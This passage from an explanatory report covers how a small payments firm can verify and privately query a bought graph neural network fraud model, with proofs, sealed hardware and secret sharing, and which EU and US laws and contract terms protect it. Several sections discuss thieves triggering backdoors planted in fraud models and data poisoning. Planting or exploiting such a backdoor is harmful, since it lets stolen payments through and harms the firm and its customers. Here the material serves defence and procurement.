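After seeing the claim, the client picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies the second table by them to get 17 and 23, then multiplies the first table by those to get 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 in place of 50, the last figure would have been 145 instead of 143. For large tables, this check takes far less work than multiplying them in full, and a false answer is unlikely to pass if the provider couldn't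 predict the random numbers. Zero-knowledge systems use more complex tests of this kind, which work on committed values, so the client never sees the tables.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports proof times for reward models, which score the answers of language models. For reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof took between 49.8 and 206.1 seconds on graphics chips, and checking one took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds.

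They also show that a valid proof of the computation isn't enough, because it may belong to another request or to an older version of the model. In their comparison, an ordinary proof still passed after they swapped six kinds of detail about the service, while their own system rejected every swap. Their system ties each proof to one request, one committed model and one set of numerical settings. Otherwise, a provider could answer a query about a thief's account with a genuine proof about somebody else's account.

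These proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to round the model before proving anything about it. When choosing the better of two answers, the rounded models agreed with the originals 93.5–99% of the time. The proofs cover only the rounded version, so a buyer should run its acceptance tests on that version.

Liao and colleagues tested transformers, not GNNs. Like transformers, GNNs consist mainly of table multiplications and simple functions, and a small GNN should take much less work to prove than a model with a billion parameters. But the proof would also have to cover the graph, including which neighbours the model used. If a provider combines the client's records with those of other clients, the client can't confirm that the other records are genuine.

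At 50 seconds a proof, proving all 5,000 of the payments firm's daily scores would take 69 hours of computing. The firm could instead wait until it has the day's scores and then request proofs for 20 chosen at random, which would take about 17 minutes. If the service had used the wrong model for 10% of the accounts, this check would have an 88% chance of catching it. If the service had cheated on only one account, the chance would be 0.4%. To guard against theft, it makes more sense to demand a proof before every large payout. Liao and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which customers use the score immediately for minor purposes but wait for the proof before paying anyone.

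### Disputes and trusted hardware

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, discusses two alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs. They differ from such proofs in the trust and computing they need and in how ready they are for use. One is optimistic checking, in which the client accepts each answer provisionally and has a fixed period to challenge it. An answer is fully checked only if it is challenged, so checking takes little computing when nobody cheats. But someone other than the provider must be able to repeat the computation, so a provider with a secret model would have to give an auditor a copy.

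The other alternative is trusted hardware. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. The processor computes a hash of the program and model in that area, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed model, and then sends encrypted records that only the sealed area can decrypt. One device can therefore both identify the model and hide the data. It should also be much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor performs the ordinary calculation without constructing a proof.

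In exchange, the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the sealed areas of chips, sometimes by tampering with the machine, and a dishonest host could try the same because it has physical access. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions and correct software, regardless of who owns the computer.

Neither a proof nor a sealed processor shows that the agreed model is free of backdoors. Liao and colleagues say they don't claim to prove that a model is well trained or unbiased. If the agreed model has a backdoor and a thief triggers it, the proof will correctly confirm that the agreed model labelled the thief "honest". A proof can, however, link the model that a buyer tested to the model that the service runs later. An auditor could inspect a model once, record its commitment, and know that each later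 proof refers to the same parameters.

### Splitting a number between servers

Secret sharing hides data by splitting each number into random-looking parts and giving each part to a different server. Suppose an account makes 40 transfers a month, and numbers wrap round at 100, so that 140 counts as 40. The client picks a random number, 73, for the first server and gives the second server 67. The two parts add up to 140, which counts as 40. Neither part alone reveals anything about the number of transfers, because each could belong to any number from 0 to 99.

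The servers can add hidden numbers without revealing them. If a neighbouring account makes 15 transfers, the client might split that into 58 and 57. The first server adds 73 and 58 to get 31 after wrapping, and the second adds 67 and 57 to get 24. The client adds 31 and 24 to get 55, the correct total.

Multiplication takes more work. The servers need a prepared set of random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* = *ab*, and they hold these only in split form. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which tells them nothing about *x* or *y* because *a* and *b* are random. They then use

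$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

If *x* is 6, *y* is 7, *a* is 4 and *b* is 5, the differences are both 2, and the right-hand side is 20 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 42. Someone has to prepare a fresh set for each multiplication, since reusing one would reveal how much the hidden numbers had changed.

With a GNN, the links are secret too, so the servers have to fetch a neighbour's data without learning which neighbour it is. Suppose they want account 3 from a list of ten. One server rotates the list by 4 places and adds 4 to the account's number. Another rotates it by 5 and adds 5. The account is now at position 12, which wraps to 2, and whoever reads position 2 doesn't know that the account started at 3. The servers also add random noise to the data so that nobody can recognise a row from its contents.

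### SecGNN: training on a hidden graph

*SecGNN* (Wang, Zheng and Jia, 2022) applies this approach to a firm that wants a cloud service to train a GNN on its private graph. The firm splits its records between two servers, which do most of the computation with help from a third. The trained model also stays split, and only the firm can reassemble the answers.

Three independent companies have to run SecGNN's servers, and none of them may collude. If the two main servers pooled their parts, they could read everything. Wang and colleagues argue that large cloud companies wouldn't risk their reputations by colluding. Wang and colleagues also assume that every server follows the agreed steps. A server that didn't could in principle corrupt the model during training, so clients still have to trust someone with the training.

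The number of links an account has can also be sensitive, so the firm adds dummy links until every account has the same number. These have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the result. The method still exposes to the servers the size of the padded graph, which account the firm asks about, and when training has stopped improving.

Padding adds few entries if no account has very many neighbours. In the tests, the busiest node had links to between 0.87% and 6.2% of the others. A payments firm may have a merchant that deals with 2,000 of its 5,000 accounts. Every account's list would then have to be padded to 2,000 neighbours, making 10 million entries in total, of which about 40,000 would be real.

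Each read also requires the servers to exchange a lot of data. To fetch one item from a list of *m*, they exchange 2*m* + 2 items, about half as many as an earlier protocol needed. If every account had just 50 neighbours after padding, collecting the data of all neighbours once would take 250,000 reads, and the servers would exchange about 2.5 billion items unless they could share work between reads.

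SecGNN suits a firm that has enough data and skill to train its own model but lacks the computers. Few small firms fit that description, because computing is usually the cheapest part of building an ordinary GNN. Hiding a ledger from a provider that already owns a trained model is a different task.

### CryptGNN: using someone else's model

CryptGNN, by Sen and colleagues, is designed to keep the client's data hidden. The model's owner splits the model's parameters among two or more servers, and the client splits its graph among the same servers. The servers compute the answer in split form and send the parts to the client. The secrets are meant to stay safe even if all but one of the servers collude with each other, with the model's owner or with a fake client.

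That requirement is much weaker than SecGNN's. It also means the payments firm could run one of the servers itself and wouldn't have to trust the others to keep its ledger private. The provider would have to agree, since that server would hold part of its model.

CryptGNN also works without a trusted helper. The servers use slower cryptography to prepare one set of random numbers for each client, and later derive new sets from it with little computation. The client computes the effect of the random noise in advance so that the servers can subtract it at the end.

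In tests with three servers, CryptGNN took 22.3 seconds for graphs with 6,890 nodes and 41,328 links, and about 75 seconds for artificial graphs with about 20,000 nodes and 200,000 links. For the larger graphs, the client uploaded 12 megabytes and each server sent about 82. With CrypTen, a general-purpose system for private machine learning, the client uploaded 3,050 megabytes and each server sent 6,103 for the same task. Accuracy was the same as without encryption.

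Most of these timings come from one computer that ran all the servers as separate programs. Sen and colleagues also rented three small Amazon machines, which took about 2.3 seconds per small graph, but all three were in the same region and belonged to the same company. Servers at independent companies would be further apart, and each prediction takes about 120 rounds of messages, so a delay of 30 milliseconds per round would add 3.6 seconds.

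#### What the servers can still see

CryptGNN reveals the type, number and order of the model's layers to the servers. It may also reveal more about the graph than the published security figure suggests. To save time, it processes the links in batches, 20 in the main tests. It hides the first account number in each batch but reveals the difference between that number and each of the others. If a batch starts with transfers from accounts 41, 41 and 47, the servers receive 0, 0 and 6, which shows that the same account sent the first two.

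Sen and colleagues calculate that the chance of reconstructing the graph correctly is at most *N*^(−2*R*), where *N* is the number of nodes and *R* the number of batches. For 5,000 accounts and 20 batches, that is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁸. But this is the chance of guessing the starting number of every batch, and a curious server operator could learn a lot without those numbers. If the payments firm has 20,000 links, each batch would expose the pattern of 1,000 of them. If the differences are ordinary subtractions, the starting numbers may not be safe either. In a list of 5,000 accounts, a batch whose differences run from 0 to 4,999 must start at account 1.

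Putting each link in its own batch would close this gap, but the servers would have to send far more data. Suppose there are three servers and ten figures per account. By the paper's formula, each server would then send about 24 megabytes in each round of combining neighbours' data with 20 batches, and about 24 gigabytes with one link per batch. The firm should at least shuffle its account numbers before each upload and use as many batches as is practical.

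| | SecGNN | CryptGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and predictions on a firm's own graph | Predictions from another party's model |
| Servers | Three | Two or more |
| Collusion allowed | None | All but one |
| Must the servers follow the steps? | Yes | Yes |
| What the servers still learn | Padded size of the graph, the account queried, when training stops improving | The model's layers, size of the graph, relative account numbers within each batch |
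| Speed | Combining neighbours' data takes about 1.5 times as long as in CryptGNN, or longer if a few nodes have most of the links | 22 seconds for 6,890 nodes and 75 seconds for 20,000 |
| Communication | 2*m* + 2 items for each read from a list of *m* | 82 megabytes per server for 20,000 nodes |

The speed comparison comes from Sen and colleagues, who tested graphs with 2,000 nodes and naturally had an interest in the result.

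### Could a small firm afford this?

The computing is affordable. A single pass through a GNN can in principle score every account at once, and one run of CryptGNN over the payments firm's whole ledger might take 20 seconds. With three servers at an assumed 10 cents an hour each, running it daily would cost less than a dollar a year. Even if the firm had to submit each account's neighbourhood separately, at 2.3 seconds each, the work would take a little over three hours a day.

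Paying people to run the system is a much larger expense. CryptGNN is a research prototype, so somebody would have to turn it into a reliable service, keep it working across several companies, and persuade the provider to upload its model in split form. A small firm is unlikely to manage this alone, but it could reasonably use such a system if the provider, or a group of providers, offered it as a finished product.

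The model would also have to work on the graphs that CryptGNN and SecGNN support, which have only one kind of node and one kind of link. The relational models that Stanford and Kumo offer use different kinds of node for customers, merchants and transfers. Sen and colleagues leave such graphs to future work, along with servers that deliberately break the protocol.

Hiding the graph could make fingerprint queries more useful. A server that sees only random-looking parts can't easily tell a test graph from a real one of similar size, so it would struggle to run the promised model only on the tests. Hiding the graph would also disable GraphRP, the defence that distorts answers when a client's graph looks unusual, because the provider could no longer inspect the graph. Some providers may refuse to offer private predictions for that reason.

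For most small firms, downloading a model is a simpler way to get both protections. If the licence allows the intended use, a firm can run RT-J or the Kumo download on its own machine, check the file's hash, and keep its ledger on site. Secret sharing is worth the trouble when the only suitable model is closed and the firm can't let the provider see its records.

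## Who answers in law and contract when a bought model fails?

When a bought model fails, the firm using it is usually liable first, because its customers have a contract with it and not with the provider. Whether the firm can recover what it pays them depends mostly on what the provider agreed to in writing. European law gives buyers some rights to information and help, but the strongest rights under the EU's AI Act apply only to uses classed as high-risk, which do not include fraud detection.

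A thief could use a backdoor to get stolen payments past the payments firm's fraud model. In the EU, the firm must normally refund a customer who did not authorise a transfer, but a customer who was tricked into sending the money often bears the loss. The model's provider loses nothing in either case unless its contract or a court makes it pay.

### Why careful providers earn too little

The provider knows how it trained the model, but the buyer can't cheaply find out. Suppose a hidden fault would cost the buyer 500,000 dollars, and the chance of one each year is 1% with a careful provider and 3% with a careless one. The buyer's average yearly loss is then 5,000 dollars with the careful provider and 15,000 with the careless one, so it should be willing to pay up to 10,000 dollars more for the careful provider. If the extra care costs 6,000 dollars per client, both sides could gain.

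But the firm can't tell careful providers from careless ones. If it thinks half of all providers are careful, it will pay at most 5,000 dollars more than it would for a model it knew came from a careless provider. The careful provider then spends an extra 6,000 dollars to earn an extra 5,000, while the careless one earns the same extra 5,000 without spending more. As careful providers become less careful or leave the market, buyers lower their offers further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars.

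The problem is worse when customers bear part of the loss. If they bear half, the firm saves only 5,000 dollars a year by choosing the careful provider, which is less than the care costs. Even a firm that knew which provider was careful would then have a financial reason to choose the other one.

A warranty could correct this. If each provider promised to pay the full 500,000 dollars after a failure, the careless provider would pay 15,000 dollars a year on average. The careful one would spend 11,000, including the extra care, so it could charge less. However, the firm would have to prove that a hidden fault caused the loss, and a backdoor looks much like an ordinary model error. If the firm could prove only one case in five, the careless provider would expect to pay 3,000 dollars a year and the careful one would still spend 7,000, so the careless provider could charge less.

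A cap on compensation weakens the warranty even more. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, which are 18,250 dollars for the firm with 5,000 accounts, the careless provider pays out about 550 dollars a year on average and the careful one about 180, so no provider would spend 6,000 dollars on being careful to save 370. But without a cap, a single fault could bankrupt a provider with 500 clients, so a high cap backed by insurance is worth more than a promise of unlimited compensation.

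Buyers could also share the cost of an audit. If an audit costs 60,000 dollars a year, the payments firm can't justify paying for one alone. But careful training is worth 4,000 dollars more to each client than it costs, so 15 clients sharing an audit that reliably identified careful providers would break even. With 40 clients, each would pay 1,500 dollars.

Someone has to organise the audit, and every client would rather read the report without paying for it. The simplest solution is for the provider to pay the auditor and add the cost to its prices, but the auditor then depends on the company it is judging. Clients can reduce that conflict of interest by choosing the auditor themselves, perhaps through a trade association.

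An auditor can check who was able to alter the training data, or repeat a training run from the same random seed, but can't show that the model has no backdoor. The audit report should identify the exact version examined, because a client can learn little about this year's model from a report on last year's.

### Who counts as the provider under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to what an AI system is for. The heaviest duties apply to systems for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A business that uses a system in its work is a "deployer".

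For a high-risk system, the legal provider must manage risks, document the system, keep training data to a set standard and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against attackers who poison training data or pre-trained components. Such attacks include most of the backdoors researchers have planted in graph models. But for credit scoring, the legal provider does the assessment without an outside inspector, so a dishonest employee's backdoor could easily go undetected.

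A deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Before a firm uses a system for credit scoring, it must also assess the system's effects on people's rights.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the duties until somebody changes its design significantly. A firm that buys a credit model in November 2027 may therefore get less legal protection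 than one that buys the same model a month later.

A buyer can become the legal provider without writing any code. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the amended text, this happens if the buyer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The table applies these rules, and the Act's definition of a provider, to a payments firm that wants to score individual customers for overdrafts.

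| How the firm gets its credit model | Likely legal provider | Help the firm can demand under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| It buys a finished credit-scoring service | The seller | Instructions for use |
| It hires a company to train a model, then runs it under its own name | The firm | A written agreement with the company |
| It downloads a pre-trained model and builds a scoring system with it | The firm | A written agreement, unless the model has a free and open-source licence |
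| It buys a fraud service and adapts it to score credit | The firm | Documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the seller ruled out high-risk uses |

Three of the four routes make the small firm responsible for a model it did not train.

### When does a change count as substantial?

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr (*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026) applies this rule to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records it was not trained or tested on, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr thinks these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification.

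Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower its shortlist cut-off in the seller's settings. The payments firm might fine-tune a credit model on recent transfers, or change the score at which it refuses an overdraft, either of which could change who gets credit. Whether the firm becomes the legal provider depends largely on which changes the seller covered in its assessment. Sellers choose which changes to include, so the firm should ask for the list before buying and check that it includes fine-tuning.

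Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk score feeds into others. A routine update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. Nobody has substantially modified any one system, yet the combination may be less safe. Similarly, if the payments firm fed its fraud score into its credit model, an update to the fraud service could change who gets an overdraft, even though the credit model's seller had changed nothing.

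### One graph model, used for credit and for fraud

Suppose the firm uses a graph model to predict which customers will repay an overdraft, and later adapts it to detect stolen payments. The Act treats the two systems differently, even though their parameters may be nearly identical.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay as high-risk when it helps decide access to an essential service, including loans and overdrafts that support a payment. The rule covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to scoring a merchant that is a limited company, but it probably does apply to scoring a sole trader.

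Fraud detection is exempt if it is the system's main purpose. The Commission says the exemption holds even if the system's output later feeds into a credit assessment. A firm could therefore pause an overdraft application after a fraud alert without turning its fraud model into a high-risk system. But if the firm retrained the model to predict missed repayments, it would probably become the legal provider of a new credit-scoring system.

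Suppose a seller markets a model as a fraud score because it flags accounts that are likely to lose the firm money, but out of every 100 flagged accounts, 20 belong to thieves and 80 to honest people who can't repay. The model mostly predicts ability to pay, so the fraud exemption would be hard to defend. The exemption for financial fraud doesn't cover searching for money-laundering rings, but the Commission still treats that use as outside the credit-scoring category unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness.

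These guidelines are a draft, and courts may read the Act differently. If the Commission's reading holds, the duties on data poisoning apply only to the credit model, although a thief has more to gain from a backdoor in the fraud model, which could let stolen money through every day. The Act's high-risk list is mainly meant to protect the people a system judges, rather than the money of the firm that uses it.

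### How much help must suppliers give?

When a firm becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, Article 25 entitles it to help from two kinds of supplier. If the firm changed someone else's finished system, the original seller must provide enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. If the firm built its own system from a supplier's model or tools, the two must sign an agreement on the information and access the firm needs. The Act's *Recital 88*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers that train, retrain or test models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues imagined a company that would protect a suspect model by voting, and it would probably count as a supplier too.

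Sellers can avoid the duty to help with a changed system by clearly stating that nobody may turn it into a high-risk one. But a sentence in the small print may not exempt the seller itself from the high-risk rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as requiring general-purpose AI providers to exclude high-risk uses consistently in all their documents. A company that advertises a graph model for credit risk could therefore have trouble disclaiming that use in its terms.

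The duty to sign an agreement has no such opt-out in the text. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that suppliers should have one unless they knew about the high-risk use and accepted it. He wants to keep the duties proportionate and leave suppliers free to run their business as they choose. Those are fair concerns, but small buyers would suffer most, because they usually accept standard terms and can't negotiate an exception. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or gave input to the series in which both of Schnurr's papers appeared, although he wrote them in a personal capacity.

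A request for information must serve a specific duty under the Act, and Schnurr proposes letting buyers ask for more when a component has more influence on the system's risks. This would favour the payments firm, because a graph model that produces the credit score determines most of the risk. The firm could therefore easily justify asking about the model's training data.

Many graph models also depend on suppliers the buyer has never dealt with. NVIDIA's Kumo model, for example, depends on the makers of TabICLv2. Schnurr recommends that each company collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is more realistic than asking a small firm to contact every supplier, but information can be lost at each step. If each company passes on 80% of what matters, about half (0.8³ = 51%) remains after three handovers.

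Some suppliers will refuse to show their training records to customers because the records contain trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that a trusted outsider could examine them and report the result. The Act doesn't provide for this directly, but the parties can arrange it by contract. One outsider could serve many buyers, which would be the shared audit described above.

A supplier that publishes its components under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to sign an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Most graph models probably don't qualify as general-purpose. Under a rough test in 2025 Commission guidance, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. RT-J was trained for 384 chip-hours, which amounts to less than 10²¹ operations, and it produces only labels and quantities. A small firm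 that downloads such a model under an open licence gets all of its parameters but may have no right to help from anyone.

### What small firms are spared

The Omnibus makes compliance easier for firms with fewer than 250 staff that fall below certain financial limits. If such a firm is legally the provider of a system, it may document the system on a simplified form and run a simpler quality-management system. Official assessors must accept the form, which the Commission has yet to provide. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will supply a questionnaire for assessing effects on people's rights, and the firm can refer to parts of its data-protection assessment instead of repeating them.

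Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches the maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of 2 million euros risks at most 60,000 euros. The Omnibus made refusal to cooperate under Article 25 punishable by a fine, so large suppliers now have a reason to answer small customers' questions.

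This relief reduces paperwork, but a small firm still has to know how its model works. If its supplier won't say what the training data were, the firm can't describe them, even on a short form.

The Act gives the buyer no compensation, and its fines go to public authorities. The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let people claim for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, but not for a business's losses or a customer's stolen money. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. To recover money lost to a bad fraud model, the buyer has to rely mainly on its contract and ordinary national law.

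### Sending customer records to a provider

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies to both the credit model and the fraud model. If the provider uses the firm's records only to answer the firm's queries, the firm is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is its processor. They need a written contract that requires the provider to follow the firm's instructions, keep the records secure, get permission before passing them to subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the records when the service ends.

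If the provider also trains its own models on the records, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. Services that pool clients' records, and so could have data on both ends of a transfer, are therefore much harder to justify legally than services that retain no data from requests.

Each transfer in a payment graph involves two people, and one of them may not be the firm's customer. That person hasn't agreed to the firm's terms and may not know that the provider exists. The firm should send only the part of the graph needed for the prediction, and replace names and account numbers with codes. This doesn't make the records anonymous, because a person's pattern of payments can identify them.

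After a data breach that puts people at risk, the firm normally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator. The GDPR requires the provider to tell the firm "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours, so the contract should set one.

### Financial firms and their technology suppliers

Financial firms in the EU have another source of rights in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, payments firms and many other financial businesses. It requires them to keep a register of their technology suppliers and leaves them fully responsible for work they outsource. A fraud-detection service that answers queries every day would normally count as a technology service under DORA, but a model that the firm downloads once and runs itself may not.

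DORA also sets many of the contract's terms. The supplier must say where it keeps the data, help after an incident, and return the data if the contract ends or the supplier fails. For an important service, which fraud screening probably is, the contract must also include audit rights, warning of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period for moving to another supplier. Financial law therefore gives the payments firm much of what the AI Act doesn't give it for fraud detection.

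The detailed rules under DORA allow several financial firms to audit a supplier together. A firm with fewer than ten staff can also agree to leave its audit rights to an independent auditor that the supplier appoints. This makes audits affordable for the smallest firms but creates the conflict of interest described earlier.

DORA was not written with backdoors in mind. An auditor working under it may check backups, passwords and staff access in detail without asking where the training data came from, so the firm has to add that question itself.

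### What cyber agencies recommend

In May 2025 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. They recommend tracking where data comes from, checking it with hashes and digital signatures, encrypting it, limiting who can see it, deleting it securely and reviewing the risks regularly.

A small firm can do most of this for its own ledger. Checking the hash of a downloaded model takes under a minute, and most business software includes encryption. But the firm can't trace the provider's data without the provider's help, and even complete openness might not be enough. Ranjan and colleagues published the 523 real databases on which they trained RT-J. An analyst who spent two hours reading each one would need about 1,050 hours, more than half a working year, and could still miss a poisoned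 record. The sensible way for a small buyer to follow this part of the advice is to ask for a bill of materials.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so a buyer depends more on its contract and the rules for its industry. Commercial software contracts often exclude all warranties and cap damages, and courts usually enforce these terms between businesses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a provider that makes false claims about its model, but the buyer may still get no compensation.

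Financial law puts the main duties on the firm that deals with the customer. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, even if a bought model made the decision, so it needs a provider that can explain its scores. Federal law also limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, which leaves much of the loss with the financial firm. Bank regulators tell banks that outsourcing a task does not reduce their responsibility for it.

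### Which contract terms are worth asking for?

The most useful contract terms let the firm notice a problem early and leave safely. The table shows which EU laws help a payments firm get each term.

| Term | What to ask for | EU law that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning, with the old version available for comparison | DORA in part, for important services |
| Permission to test | The right to send unusual queries, including fingerprint queries, and to share the results with an auditor | DORA for important services; the AI Act if the firm is the legal provider of a credit model |
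| Training records | The data sources, any earlier model, and who could alter them | The AI Act, in the same case |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours, including for suspected tampering with the model | The GDPR for personal data; DORA for help afterwards |
| Exit | Enough time to move, and a copy of the firm's data in a usable format | DORA; the Data Act for cloud services |
| Deletion | Written confirmation that the provider has erased the records, and a ban on training with them | The GDPR |
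| Compensation | A higher limit for hidden faults than for ordinary errors | None that sets an amount |

A provider may mistake the firm's tests for an attempt to copy the model. The contract's permission to test should therefore name the kinds of test the firm plans to run and set a yearly limit on queries, so that the provider can tell testing from theft.

A small buyer would struggle to get these terms, though it is harder to say how often one succeeds. If a provider's lawyer charges 300 dollars an hour and needs 20 hours to negotiate a special contract, the work costs 6,000 dollars. That is a third of what the payments firm pays in a year, but only 0.3% of the annual fees from a client that pays a hundred times as much. The provider therefore has good reason to offer the small firm only standard terms.

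The law can help by putting the terms into the standard contract. A provider that sells to any bank in the EU needs a set of DORA terms, and a small payments firm can ask for the same set without a negotiation. The AI Office may also publish free, voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes some unfair terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. For instance, a provider can't use such a term to escape liability for gross negligence in its duties over a client's data. But the Data Act doesn't cover a clause about the model's accuracy.

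Small firms can also negotiate together. Forty firms like this one would pay a provider a combined 730,000 dollars a year, and the same 6,000 dollars of legal work would be less than 1% of that. A firm that has to negotiate alone should start by asking for notice of changes, deletion, and permission to test, which an honest provider can grant at little expense. If the provider refuses even those, the firm has reason to doubt it before paying anything.
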